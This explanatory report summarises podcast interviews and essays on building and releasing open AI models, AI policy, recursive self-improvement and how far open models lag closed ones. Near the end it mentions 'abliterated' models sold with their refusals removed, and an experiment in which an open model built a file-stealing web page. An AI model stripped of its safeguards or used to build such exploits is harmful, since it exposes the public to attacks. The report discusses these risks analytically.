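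The 7-billion-parameter model showed both signs even though it trained successfully, so the team could test fixes on it in runs of about 12 hours. They could also compare it with LLM360's fully open Amber, which didn't have these problems. The biggest difference between the first OLMo and OLMo 2 was the initialization, the random numbers a network starts from. The first OLMo's scheme beat the alternative for the first 100 or 200 billion tokens, and its problems only appeared after a trillion or more, so the team would have chosen the wrong scheme from a short experiment. OLMo 2 went back to a plain normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02.

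Groeneveld remembered feeling that he and his colleagues were "the training team that couldn't train at all", but the repair is some of the work he is proudest of at Ai2. He thought a lab isn't trying hard enough if all its training runs succeed.

Lambert was interviewing colleagues. He and all three guests co-wrote the model's technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini et al., 2024). In an Interconnects essay on the first OLMo, he called this line of work "probably the main reason" he joined Ai2. Their familiarity helped when Luca Soldaini, one of the data leads, said the two final models had taken more than 5 million GPU hours. Groeneveld doubted the figure and calculated that 5 trillion tokens at 7,000 a second would take about 200,000 hours for the smaller model. Soldaini checked and revised the total for both models to 500,000.

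Arcee ran into trouble at a similar point. Lucas Atkins, its chief technology officer, said that in the first ten days of training Trinity Large, runs repeatedly looked healthy for about a trillion tokens before some of the model's 256 experts began to collapse. After those ten days, training was very stable. Arcee had practiced on two smaller models, which took more than 30 days and about 45 days to train on 512 chips. It had also limited the number of new techniques it tried at once, leaving out 8-bit training. It did adopt Muon, a newer algorithm for updating a model's weights, because Moonshot had used it successfully to train Kimi, although nobody had trained a model of Kimi's size with the older Adam algorithm for comparison.

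Ant Group tried 8-bit training, which DeepSeek had used to save time and memory. Chen Liang, an engineer on Ant's team, told Interconnects that DeepSeek's recipe was sometimes slower than ordinary 16-bit training because the chips had to convert numbers before and after each large multiplication. Ant sped it up by merging one of the conversions with the step before it. The conversion also divides each column of numbers by its largest value, so a column with one very large number can have its small ones rounded to zero. Ant fixed this by normalizing the quantities that attention compares, and tested the change on a 100-billion-parameter model before the trillion-parameter one.

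These admissions are the most useful evidence, since a company has little reason to invent a failed run or a slow recipe. They also show how much the builders relied on each other's publications. Ai2 learned what could go wrong from the long training logs of Meta's OPT, a model Groeneveld didn't think was very good. Arcee adapted a DeepSeek method for spreading work evenly among experts.

### Talent, politics and organization

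In the outline he sent before his July 2025 interview, Taylor claimed that most large language model projects are "not talent-bound, but politics-bound", and that Llama 4, Meta's disappointing release of that spring, was a failure of organization. He argued on the podcast that machine learning is an experimental science, where results depend on hard work, good infrastructure and computing power. In his view, the big labs all have capable people, so a bad model usually means resources didn't reach them. He acknowledged that he was generalizing from his own experience, which included working on Llama.

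Lambert brought up reports by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Meta had changed Llama 4's data mix halfway through training. He suggested that managers might have wanted their own data in the model to help them get promoted. But he didn't think most labs treated their leading models this way, or that Meta normally did, and he blamed the pressure the team was under. Taylor replied that every lab is chaotic and changes direction every week. That weakens his explanation of Llama 4, because chaos alone can't explain why one lab failed if all of them are chaotic. He also thought the chaos mattered little in the long run, as long as labs kept getting more computing power.

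Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice-presidents leading Nvidia's Nemotron models, said in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* that groups within Nvidia had been building overlapping models and datasets and publishing papers that barely acknowledged one another's work. Running k separate projects took k times as many GPUs as running one. Catanzaro considered letting only people on Nemotron publish AI papers, but decided this would breed resentment. He said "invitation and not control" worked.

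The leaders first agreed among themselves, then divided the project into about 20 areas, each with a "pilot in command" who makes the decisions and documents them. Meetings are open to other staff, and anyone can submit an idea through an internal website. The team also runs what Catanzaro calls integration studies, which combine perhaps a hundred ideas and check whether the result beats the previous version. Academic experiments usually isolate the effect of one idea. About 500 people worked more or less full-time on Nemotron in January 2026, and Nvidia invited about 2,000 to its all-hands meeting. Catanzaro credits the reorganization for much of Nemotron's progress in 2025, but Nvidia also became more willing to invest in open models that year, and his account can't establish how much each contributed.

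In June 2026, Lambert told Finbarr Timbers on Interconnects that complicated post-training means "wrangling an org chart", and that Olmo 3 had pushed against the limits of what Ai2 could organize. Ai2 had added reasoning to its existing three-stage recipe, which was easier than rebuilding DeepSeek's recipe but, in Lambert's view, left less room for improvement. The resulting reasoning model was rather rigid and came out late. Timbers said releasing it nine months after DeepSeek's R1 was "not bad", though six would have been nicer. Lambert conceded that DeepSeek's approach might not have helped models as small as Ai2's.

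Lambert's account supports Taylor's view that organization can limit a model, but he described a lack of capacity and did not mention infighting. Arcee had a similar problem. The 13 people training its models would otherwise have been customizing models for clients, so it cut back its client work sharply before the big run.

Taylor also suggested that Chinese labs succeed because, once somebody has shown that an idea works and the rest is engineering, Chinese companies are very good at concentrating resources on it and the government is good at backing winners. He asked why a group from Tsinghua University could quickly produce a leading model when nobody from MIT had. Lambert objected that the group, Z.ai, was a start-up spun out of Tsinghua and that an American university could produce one too. He thought Taylor's theory would make a viral tweet but wasn't entirely true, and was more interested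 in why the Chinese labs were all releasing their models. Taylor himself had warned against generalizing, and mentioned Qwen's GSPO as an example of Chinese innovation.

Ant's interview fits Taylor's description fairly well. Richard Bian, who leads product and growth for the Ling models, said DeepSeek's success persuaded Ant to begin in February 2025, and that the chief technology officer brought several teams together to work only on this. Ant had a trillion-parameter model about eight months later. But Arcee, with far fewer people, went from a 4.5-billion-parameter model to a 400-billion-parameter one in six months. Both companies started from methods that other labs had published, which may explain their speed better than anything specific to China.

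Some of Lambert's essays shaped the questions he asked in these conversations, but because he wrote them before the interviews, they can't be used to check his guests' answers. The page for Taylor's episode recommends Lambert's pieces on managing training organizations and on Llama 4. Before the Ant interview, Interconnects had ranked 19 Chinese labs and picked out Ling 1T in its October roundup.

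### Why they release their models

Ai2 makes its models for other researchers. Groeneveld compared OLMo to Python, which won over programmers while Microsoft and Apple were promoting languages of their own. He hoped a university group with 200 H100s would test an idea on small models, and Ai2 would then try it on a model ten times the size. Serving other researchers was also a reason to stay with dense models, which outsiders find easier to modify.

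This openness makes Ai2's work harder. Kyle Lo, the other data lead, called preparing data for release a huge "time sink". Soldaini said people often offer to sell Ai2 data but refuse once they hear it would be published. Releasing models takes work too. Ai2 released a July 2024 version of OLMo without a blog post, and it was so hard to use that the team usually steered researchers to the April version.

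For Ant, which runs the Alipay payment service, language models are a long-term investment in its finance, insurance and technology businesses. Bian explained its openness with a poker comparison, in which the player with the most chips can play however they like, but a latecomer does best by following what works and staying open. Lambert adds in his introduction that Western companies probably won't pay for a Chinese lab's services, so free models are its only way to reach them. But Ant is less open than Ai2. According to the European Open Source AI Index's entry *Ling*, the next version, from February 2026, had an MIT licence and published fine-tuning data, but Ant didn't disclose the pretraining data. Bian also said the team was being "intentionally vague" about post-training because it had papers on the way.

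Arcee used to customize other companies' models. Mark McQuade, its founder, said this became difficult when Meta pulled back from open models and American clients refused to use Chinese ones. In July 2025 Arcee decided to train its own, committing 65 to 70% of its capital and not pursuing revenue while it did so. It had tried charging larger companies for an earlier model and for MergeKit, its tool for combining models, but Atkins realized that a customer's researcher could rebuild MergeKit in a week. He now calls open source "an unbelievable marketing tactic" and expects to earn money from customization and hosting.

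Arcee's episode came out on the day the company launched Trinity Large. Lambert wrote that he would start trying the model after posting the episode, so he was relying on Arcee's word for how good it was. The company told much the same story elsewhere. Atkins gave another interview that day, which TBPN Digest's *Arcee AI launches 400B-parameter sovereign US language model* (2026) summarizes, and McQuade told VentureBeat that Western developers had stopped releasing open models. These accounts all come from the same two executives, so their agreement adds little evidence. The financial figures also don't quite match. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* puts the share of venture capital spent at roughly half, though it may be counting from a different total.

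Atkins aimed to match DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen in post-training within about six months, a goal outsiders could check. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, the page for the follow-up reasoning model, suggests the company partly met that goal. The model scored 96.3 on AIME 2025, level with Kimi K2.5 and ahead of GLM-5. It trailed GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs (63.2 to 72.8), and on IFBench, Ai2's test of following instructions (52.3 to 72.3).

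Nvidia has the most secure business reason to build open models. Catanzaro said Nemotron's first purpose is to help Nvidia design chips. The company has to know years ahead which kinds of arithmetic and model design to speed up, and customers don't share that knowledge because it is expensive to acquire. For example, Nvidia was pretraining the larger Nemotron 3 models with 4-bit numbers, which its newest chips process very quickly. Chip design explains why Nvidia trains models. It gives them away for Nemotron's second purpose, supporting developers outside the company, since Nvidia can sell more chips whenever AI use grows.

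Catanzaro had benefited from the same strategy as a student at Berkeley in 2006, when Nvidia's chief scientist came to promote CUDA, its new system for programming graphics chips. He rewrote part of a machine learning program in 15 minutes, and it ran about 200 times faster. Nvidia now releases data and training methods as well as models, and Invezz's *Nvidia unveils Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the company's Open Model License covers them. Lambert pointed out that publishing pretraining data carries legal risk for any company. Catanzaro agreed that releasing it took courage and admitted that Nvidia still had to work on making models run smoothly everywhere on release day.

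Nvidia's reasons still held in the second half of 2026. It had followed Nano with the 120-billion-parameter Super and, in June, Ultra, and by August it listed more than 250 open datasets. Constellation Research's *Nvidia Nemotron* also describes the models as a way to protect Nvidia's main business. Ant kept releasing models too, including Ling-2.6-1T (Noqta, *Ant Group Open-Sources Ling-2.6-1T, a Trillion-Parameter Model Built for Agents*). By August, Ant Ling was selling access to its models while still promoting its open research. Bian's argument applies to a company that is behind, so Ant would have less reason to stay open if it caught up.

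Arcee kept the Apache 2.0 license for its reasoning model and found users. NVIDIA, which has an interest because Arcee trained on its chips, reports that Trinity Large's preview version handled 3.37 trillion tokens in two months on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. It is less certain that this usage can pay for the next model. Even if Arcee had earned its output price of $0.90 per million on every token, it would have received about $3 million, against the $20 million it spent.

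Ai2's reason for building open models doesn't depend on sales, and it kept publishing fully open ones. Willison (2025) quotes the release announcement for one of them, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. But Ai2 had difficulty keeping up, and by the summer of 2026 both Lambert and Timbers had left.

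## What guests said about regulation, risk and the pace of AI progress

The developers in those episodes could release their models because no law restricted such releases. California was considering a law that would restrict them when Dean Ball first came on the podcast in June 2024.

### SB 1047 and open models

The version of SB 1047 that reached the governor covered the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. California could have sued a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to a catastrophe.

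Rules like these are hard to apply to open models, because nobody can recall a copy from someone else's computer. Amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, but the developer still had some responsibility for modified versions unless someone else spent at least $10 million fine-tuning the model.

Interconnects' *Interviewing Dean Ball on AI policy* lists among its topics fine-tuning, what a minor AI disaster would do to the debate, and whether Meta would release its 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Meta released it in July. By the usual rule of thumb, training the model took about 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the threshold, so any direct effect on open models would have come with the next generation.

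Lambert was interested in the coalition that SB 1047 had created. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* suggests that the open-source community's campaign against the bill could be a turning point for AI regulation. Ball became a prominent critic of the bill and debated it with one of its sponsors in Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. The host thought the amended bill was less ambitious but probably better.

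Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a test based on size and cost could miss smaller models put to dangerous uses. The law professor Kevin Frazier said on Lawfare's podcast that the bill had by then become a litmus test for membership in the AI safety community. But in 2025 Ball, impressed by what reasoning models could do, supported California's successor bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

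### Trask on testing a model without seeing it

Any regulator who wants evidence about a private model has a practical problem. The lab won't hand over its weights, and the testers may not want to reveal their questions, since the lab could train on them. Andrew Trask's OpenMined builds software for situations like this, and much of his October 2024 interview was about secure enclaves. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A test would go roughly like this:

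1. The lab and the tester agree on a program that runs the test, and on what it may reveal, such as a single score.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a digital fingerprint of it with a key from the manufacturer.
3. Both sides check the signature, which tells them that the enclave is running the code they agreed on.
4. The lab sends its weights and the tester sends its questions, each encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
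5. The enclave runs the test and releases the score.

The same steps work for a researcher who wants to study hospital records or a social network's logs. Everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, though, and researchers have broken into enclaves before. A tester who can ask enough questions may also learn more than the owner intended. A good score shows only that the model in the enclave passed. The enclave should also sign a fingerprint of the weights so that others can check whether the lab later sells the same model.

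*Interviewing Andrew Trask on how language models should store (and access) information* (2024) connects the idea to Anthropic's work with the UK's AI Safety Institute, which had tested Claude 3.5 before its release. Trask and Lambert then spent about 20 minutes on models that keep some of their text in a separate store and look it up when answering. A publisher could withdraw a book from such a model by deleting it from the store, without retraining the network.

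### Narayanan on open models and the limits of scaling

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, was one of about 25 people who wrote a paper on the marginal risk of open models, meaning how much they add to what attackers can already do, given existing defences. In *Interviewing Arvind Narayanan on making sense of AI hype*, Lambert summarized the paper as finding little added risk in most areas, with sexual deepfakes of real people as the clear exception. Narayanan accepted the summary but said the paper wasn't definitive "by any stretch of the imagination". Lambert wondered whether models like o1, released three weeks earlier, would be harder to fit into this analysis.

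Narayanan thought safety testers were wrong to examine models alone. An attacker would build a larger system around a model, so testers should do the same. Companies avoid this because it looks bad, and it may be illegal, but cybersecurity researchers have worked this way for more than 30 years. Lambert thought governments should pay for this testing.

Narayanan's benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. He chose a modest task because he thought claims about fully automated scientists were "way overhyped". His team more than doubled the score of AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, with a couple of days' work on prompts and checks. He concluded that AI would automate jobs through many such adaptations of a general system, without needing one model that did everything unaided.

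The best agent in the original 2024 paper solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, declared the benchmark solved. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the team's own agent software and 78% with Claude Code, which rose to 95% after grading errors were corrected. Narayanan was right about how much the surrounding software matters, but the task he thought realistic for 2024 stopped being a challenge after little more than a year.

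On scaling, Lambert offered a theory borrowed from chip manufacturing. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability r, it finishes without an error with probability

rⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. At 99.99%, the chance is 90%. A tiny improvement in each step could therefore make a long task practical. This calculation assumes that a single mistake ruins the task, though a good agent catches some of its own mistakes. Lambert still thought the labs would have to do a great deal of work to turn that reliability into products.

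Narayanan agreed and went further, arguing that much of what a doctor or lawyer knows comes from working in an organization. He therefore expected AI to learn it only by being used, first by a hundred people and then by a thousand, as had happened with self-driving cars. He was at least 90% confident that many other fields would follow this pattern. Lambert thought purely digital work could change much faster. Narayanan replied that they differed over how much of medicine or law is purely digital.

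Developments in software have since supported Lambert's view. In 2024 Narayanan considered agents too unreliable for consumers or businesses, but by March 2026 Lambert was using them for hard engineering tasks he hadn't had time for before. However, programming is among the most digital kinds of work, so this doesn't settle the argument about hospitals and courts.

### Ball on government control

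Ball returned in March 2026, as news broke that the US government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, wanted Anthropic to drop restrictions on how the department could use Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop a couple of them. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, President Trump then banned Claude from government systems, and Hegseth announced the designation. Ball and Lambert strongly disagreed with it.

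In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Ball said he went into AI policy because he expected this kind of conflict. He thought people would depend on advanced AI to speak and work, and governments would want control of it, partly for good security reasons and partly to protect their own power. He called open weights the "insurance policy", since no government can switch off a model that people already have on their own machines. Foreign officials had told him they feared Washington might disable public services that ran on American closed models. He expected the dispute to increase that fear, and therefore demand for open models.

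The damage the designation could do depended on its scope. Ball described the threat as a ban on any business between military contractors and Anthropic, which would cut Anthropic off from Nvidia's chips and Amazon's cloud, though he said the government had no power to impose such a ban. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* quotes Anthropic's narrower reading, that the order covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Department of War contracts.

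Stronger confirmation of Ball's argument came in June, when the government prohibited foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models, as Lambert noted in *Interconnects*. This was very close to what the foreign officials had feared, and it affected customers who had no part in the original dispute.

Lambert accepted that demand would grow but didn't see who would pay. A company can give models away to sell something else, as Nvidia does, but nobody had given away one that might cost a trillion dollars. Weights alone were also becoming less useful. He guessed that a very large open model would need 80 servers costing $100,000 a day, plus tools and expertise, to work like Claude.

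He could imagine persuading a billionaire, or slowly assembling a consortium of companies that each put in a few million dollars. Ball suggested sovereign wealth and pension funds, but he disliked the idea of a global consortium, and Lambert thought one would produce worse AI. Ball was more enthusiastic about a market for trading computing power like electricity, an idea from the Trump administration's AI action plan, which he had worked on.

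Both expected a bad few years for open models. Ball was "fairly bearish" about the next five years and optimistic after that. He worried most that officials who had ignored AI would panic and nationalize the leading labs, which he said could be among the most tyrannical acts in American history. But he doubted it would happen, because he thought American institutions were too disorganized to carry out their worst ideas. He has since joined one of those labs, and announced in Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would build a team there to shape its policy on frontier AI.

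### Denain on self-improving AI

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the idea that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI, which will speed up research further. Ball and Lambert discussed it in March. Lambert thought the gains were "insane" but would level off. He argued that going from no software engineers to a hundred lets a researcher explore far more ideas, but going from a hundred to ten thousand mostly adds new ways for things to go wrong. Ball also expected the gains to level off, though he thought self-improvement would help American labs pull far ahead within five years. Narayanan distinguished RSI from artificial general intelligence, two ideas that people often merge. He used to assume that achieving the first would amount to achieving the second, but by 2024 he expected RSI to be much easier.

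By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning that recursive self-improvement (RSI) might be close. Lambert asked Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads the insights team at the research group Epoch AI, what the companies were seeing. He considered Denain a moderate, about one step closer than himself to believing in fast progress. Denain told Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that the companies' published measurements weren't strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration, or of AI taking over the whole job of an AI researcher.

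The figure that struck Denain most came from OpenAI, where researchers' spending on Codex, the company's programming agent, was doubling every month. At that rate, spending would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Denain took this as some evidence that researchers were getting a lot of value from the tool, but he said the chart might leave out work they had previously done with ChatGPT. For example, if a team's total AI spending stayed at $100,000 a month while its Codex spending rose from $1,000 to $64,000, Codex spending would have doubled six times without the team using any more AI.

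Even if total use did grow that quickly, spending measures what goes into research and is a poor guide to what comes out. If writing code takes up half of a project and AI makes that instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as it used to. Denain suggested some more informative measures that the labs might be tracking internally. A pretraining team, for example, could watch its compute multipliers, which measure how much less computing a new method needs to reach the same result. A sudden jump in these would be an early warning. He didn't think the recent alarm proved that anyone had seen such a jump.

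Lambert suspected that some of the alarm came from changes in the labs' culture, and said he was much more interested in evidence. He was a little surprised that reasonable people had started talking about extinction again on the basis of "very, very early measurements". Denain was very uncertain about that risk but took it seriously, and he thought public evidence already justified tracking whether AI was accelerating its own development. He couldn't say when the feedback loop would really take hold.

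Lambert's own essay on the subject is titled *Lossy self-improvement*, which fits the ceiling he described to Ball. In a December episode on RSI and its limits, he and Florian Brand discussed PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives an AI agent a small base model, one H100 chip and ten hours, and measures how well it can post-train the model. Unlike Codex spending, the benchmark tests a piece of AI research directly, but a ten-hour job on one chip is much simpler than the recipes with ten specialist teachers that Finbarr Timbers had described.

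### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

Ball and Lambert agreed in March that the gap between American closed models and the best open ones was growing, and would keep growing because the leaders had more computing power, data and talent. But Lambert was puzzled that it wasn't already larger, since he guessed the leading American companies were spending ten times as much as the Chinese labs. Ball suspected that part of the gap didn't show up in benchmarks, and that many people use AI as a better search engine, a task with little room for improvement.

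Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Lambert measures an open model's lag as the time since the release of the most recent closed model it beats. In December he asked Brand to estimate the lag for Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon had released the day before. Brand guessed four to five months, and Lambert had calculated six. American open models had usually been eight or nine months behind and Chinese ones four to six, so Ergo was the first American model to come close to the Chinese range.

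This method tends to overstate the lag slightly. Suppose closed models score 35 in June and 42 in July, and an open model scores 38 in December. By this method, the open model is six months behind because the closed model it beats came out in June, but a better closed model has existed for only five months.

A model's ranking can depend on the choice of test. When Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it ranked third or fourth on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it was about 20 points behind Astra on Terminal-Bench Science. Brand told Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, that the index relied on fairly short tasks with clear goals, while Kimi seemed weaker when it had to explore. Lambert thought exploration was the main reason to run a three-trillion-parameter model, since smaller ones handle routine coding faster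 and more cheaply.

Days later Artificial Analysis replaced its index with one that gives science a quarter of the weight, and eight closed models scored higher than Kimi. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, judged that the old index had made open models look better than they were. So the gap between open and closed models has widened on some tests of difficult work, as he and Ball predicted, but by December the usual lag in months hadn't clearly grown. Ball's forecast covered five years, so it could still come true.

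Chinese labs may stay so close partly because they distil closed models, training on answers from Claude or ChatGPT. This possibility came up in the July episode with Brand, and in September Denain and Lambert discussed it for 13 minutes, about four times as long as they discussed the size of the gap. The difference in resources is large, with Anthropic spending over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

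Lambert's October essay on the index explains the race mostly in terms of reinforcement learning. Labs gain a lot by training on tasks that resemble the tests, and some open labs may depend on buying those tasks, which takes time. He also thinks open labs tune their models to benchmarks, the best a little and the worst a lot. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (Tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists distillation as one of several kinds of American help, alongside smuggled chips and purchased training tasks. It gives distillation particular attention because distillation may matter a good deal and is relatively easy to stop.

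Anthropic and OpenAI published their defences against distillation in October and November 2026. If Chinese models now fall further behind, distillation may have been important, but the result will be hard to interpret because the US government was also moving that November to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad.

### Whether open models are safe to release

Denain and Lambert also spent ten minutes on whether open or closed models are safer. Lambert had answered publicly in June in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an opinion piece he wrote with the technology writer Kevin Xu. Several newspapers and magazines turned it down. Lambert and Xu argue that openness makes models safer because more engineers can find bugs and remove unwanted behaviour such as censorship. They add that American start-ups rely on Chinese open models and that a ban would push other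 countries towards China. They concede only that open models near the frontier are "worth monitoring".

Anyone who can remove censorship from a model can also remove its refusals. By October companies were selling access to "abliterated" models, which have lost their tendency to refuse. Brand and Lambert discussed these models on the podcast.

They were recording during what people had begun to call Black October, when researchers disclosed a series of critical software flaws, including PHP2Shell, which affected the language behind a large share of websites. A few weeks earlier Lambert had written that the world would have been "fine" if Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic had withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability, had been open-weight. The podcast asked whether he and Brand had been wrong, and Lambert answered five days later in *Was I wrong about open models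 & cyber risks?*

His main evidence was GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that he considered as capable as Mythos had been. Its weights had been public for over a month without obvious disaster. He also argued that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page. Many criminals already make money from methods such as phishing and have little reason to change. Lambert expected companies to adopt open models faster than most attackers, who have less money.

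Epoch AI's experiment is the kind of test Narayanan had asked for two years earlier. It showed a more dangerous ability than Lambert's summary suggests, since the victim only has to open a page. The comparison with Mythos has a larger weakness, because defenders had several months to fix software with Mythos and similar models before GLM-5.3 came out. If Mythos had been open in April, attackers would have had it from the first day. A quiet month in the autumn is also weak evidence that there were no secret intrusions, and Lambert himself thought hostile governments had probably used these models to collect information.

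He largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it" and pointed out he wasn't a cybersecurity expert. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change in how the whole industry handles software, and that some people in AI safety had described the danger reasonably. By mid-November Lambert was writing that a major hack using a popular Chinese open-weight model was "a matter of when, not if".

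He still opposed restrictions. He thought a ban would be easy to impose but hard to undo, and that it would concentrate power and reduce safety research. He also still did not think open models would overtake closed ones. While at Ai2, he had told Turing Post that they would never catch up and that their real value was as an engine for research.

Lambert's outlook on American open models changed more than once. In March he told Ball he felt "increasingly lost" about how to keep them going. In November he called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback, because Huang had funded open models and defended them in Washington. By December Huang was back, Amazon had released Ergo, and Lambert was "cautiously very optimistic". He told Brand that companies needed models from trusted American suppliers, because a single cyberattack using a Chinese model could lead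 the government to cut off access to them all.
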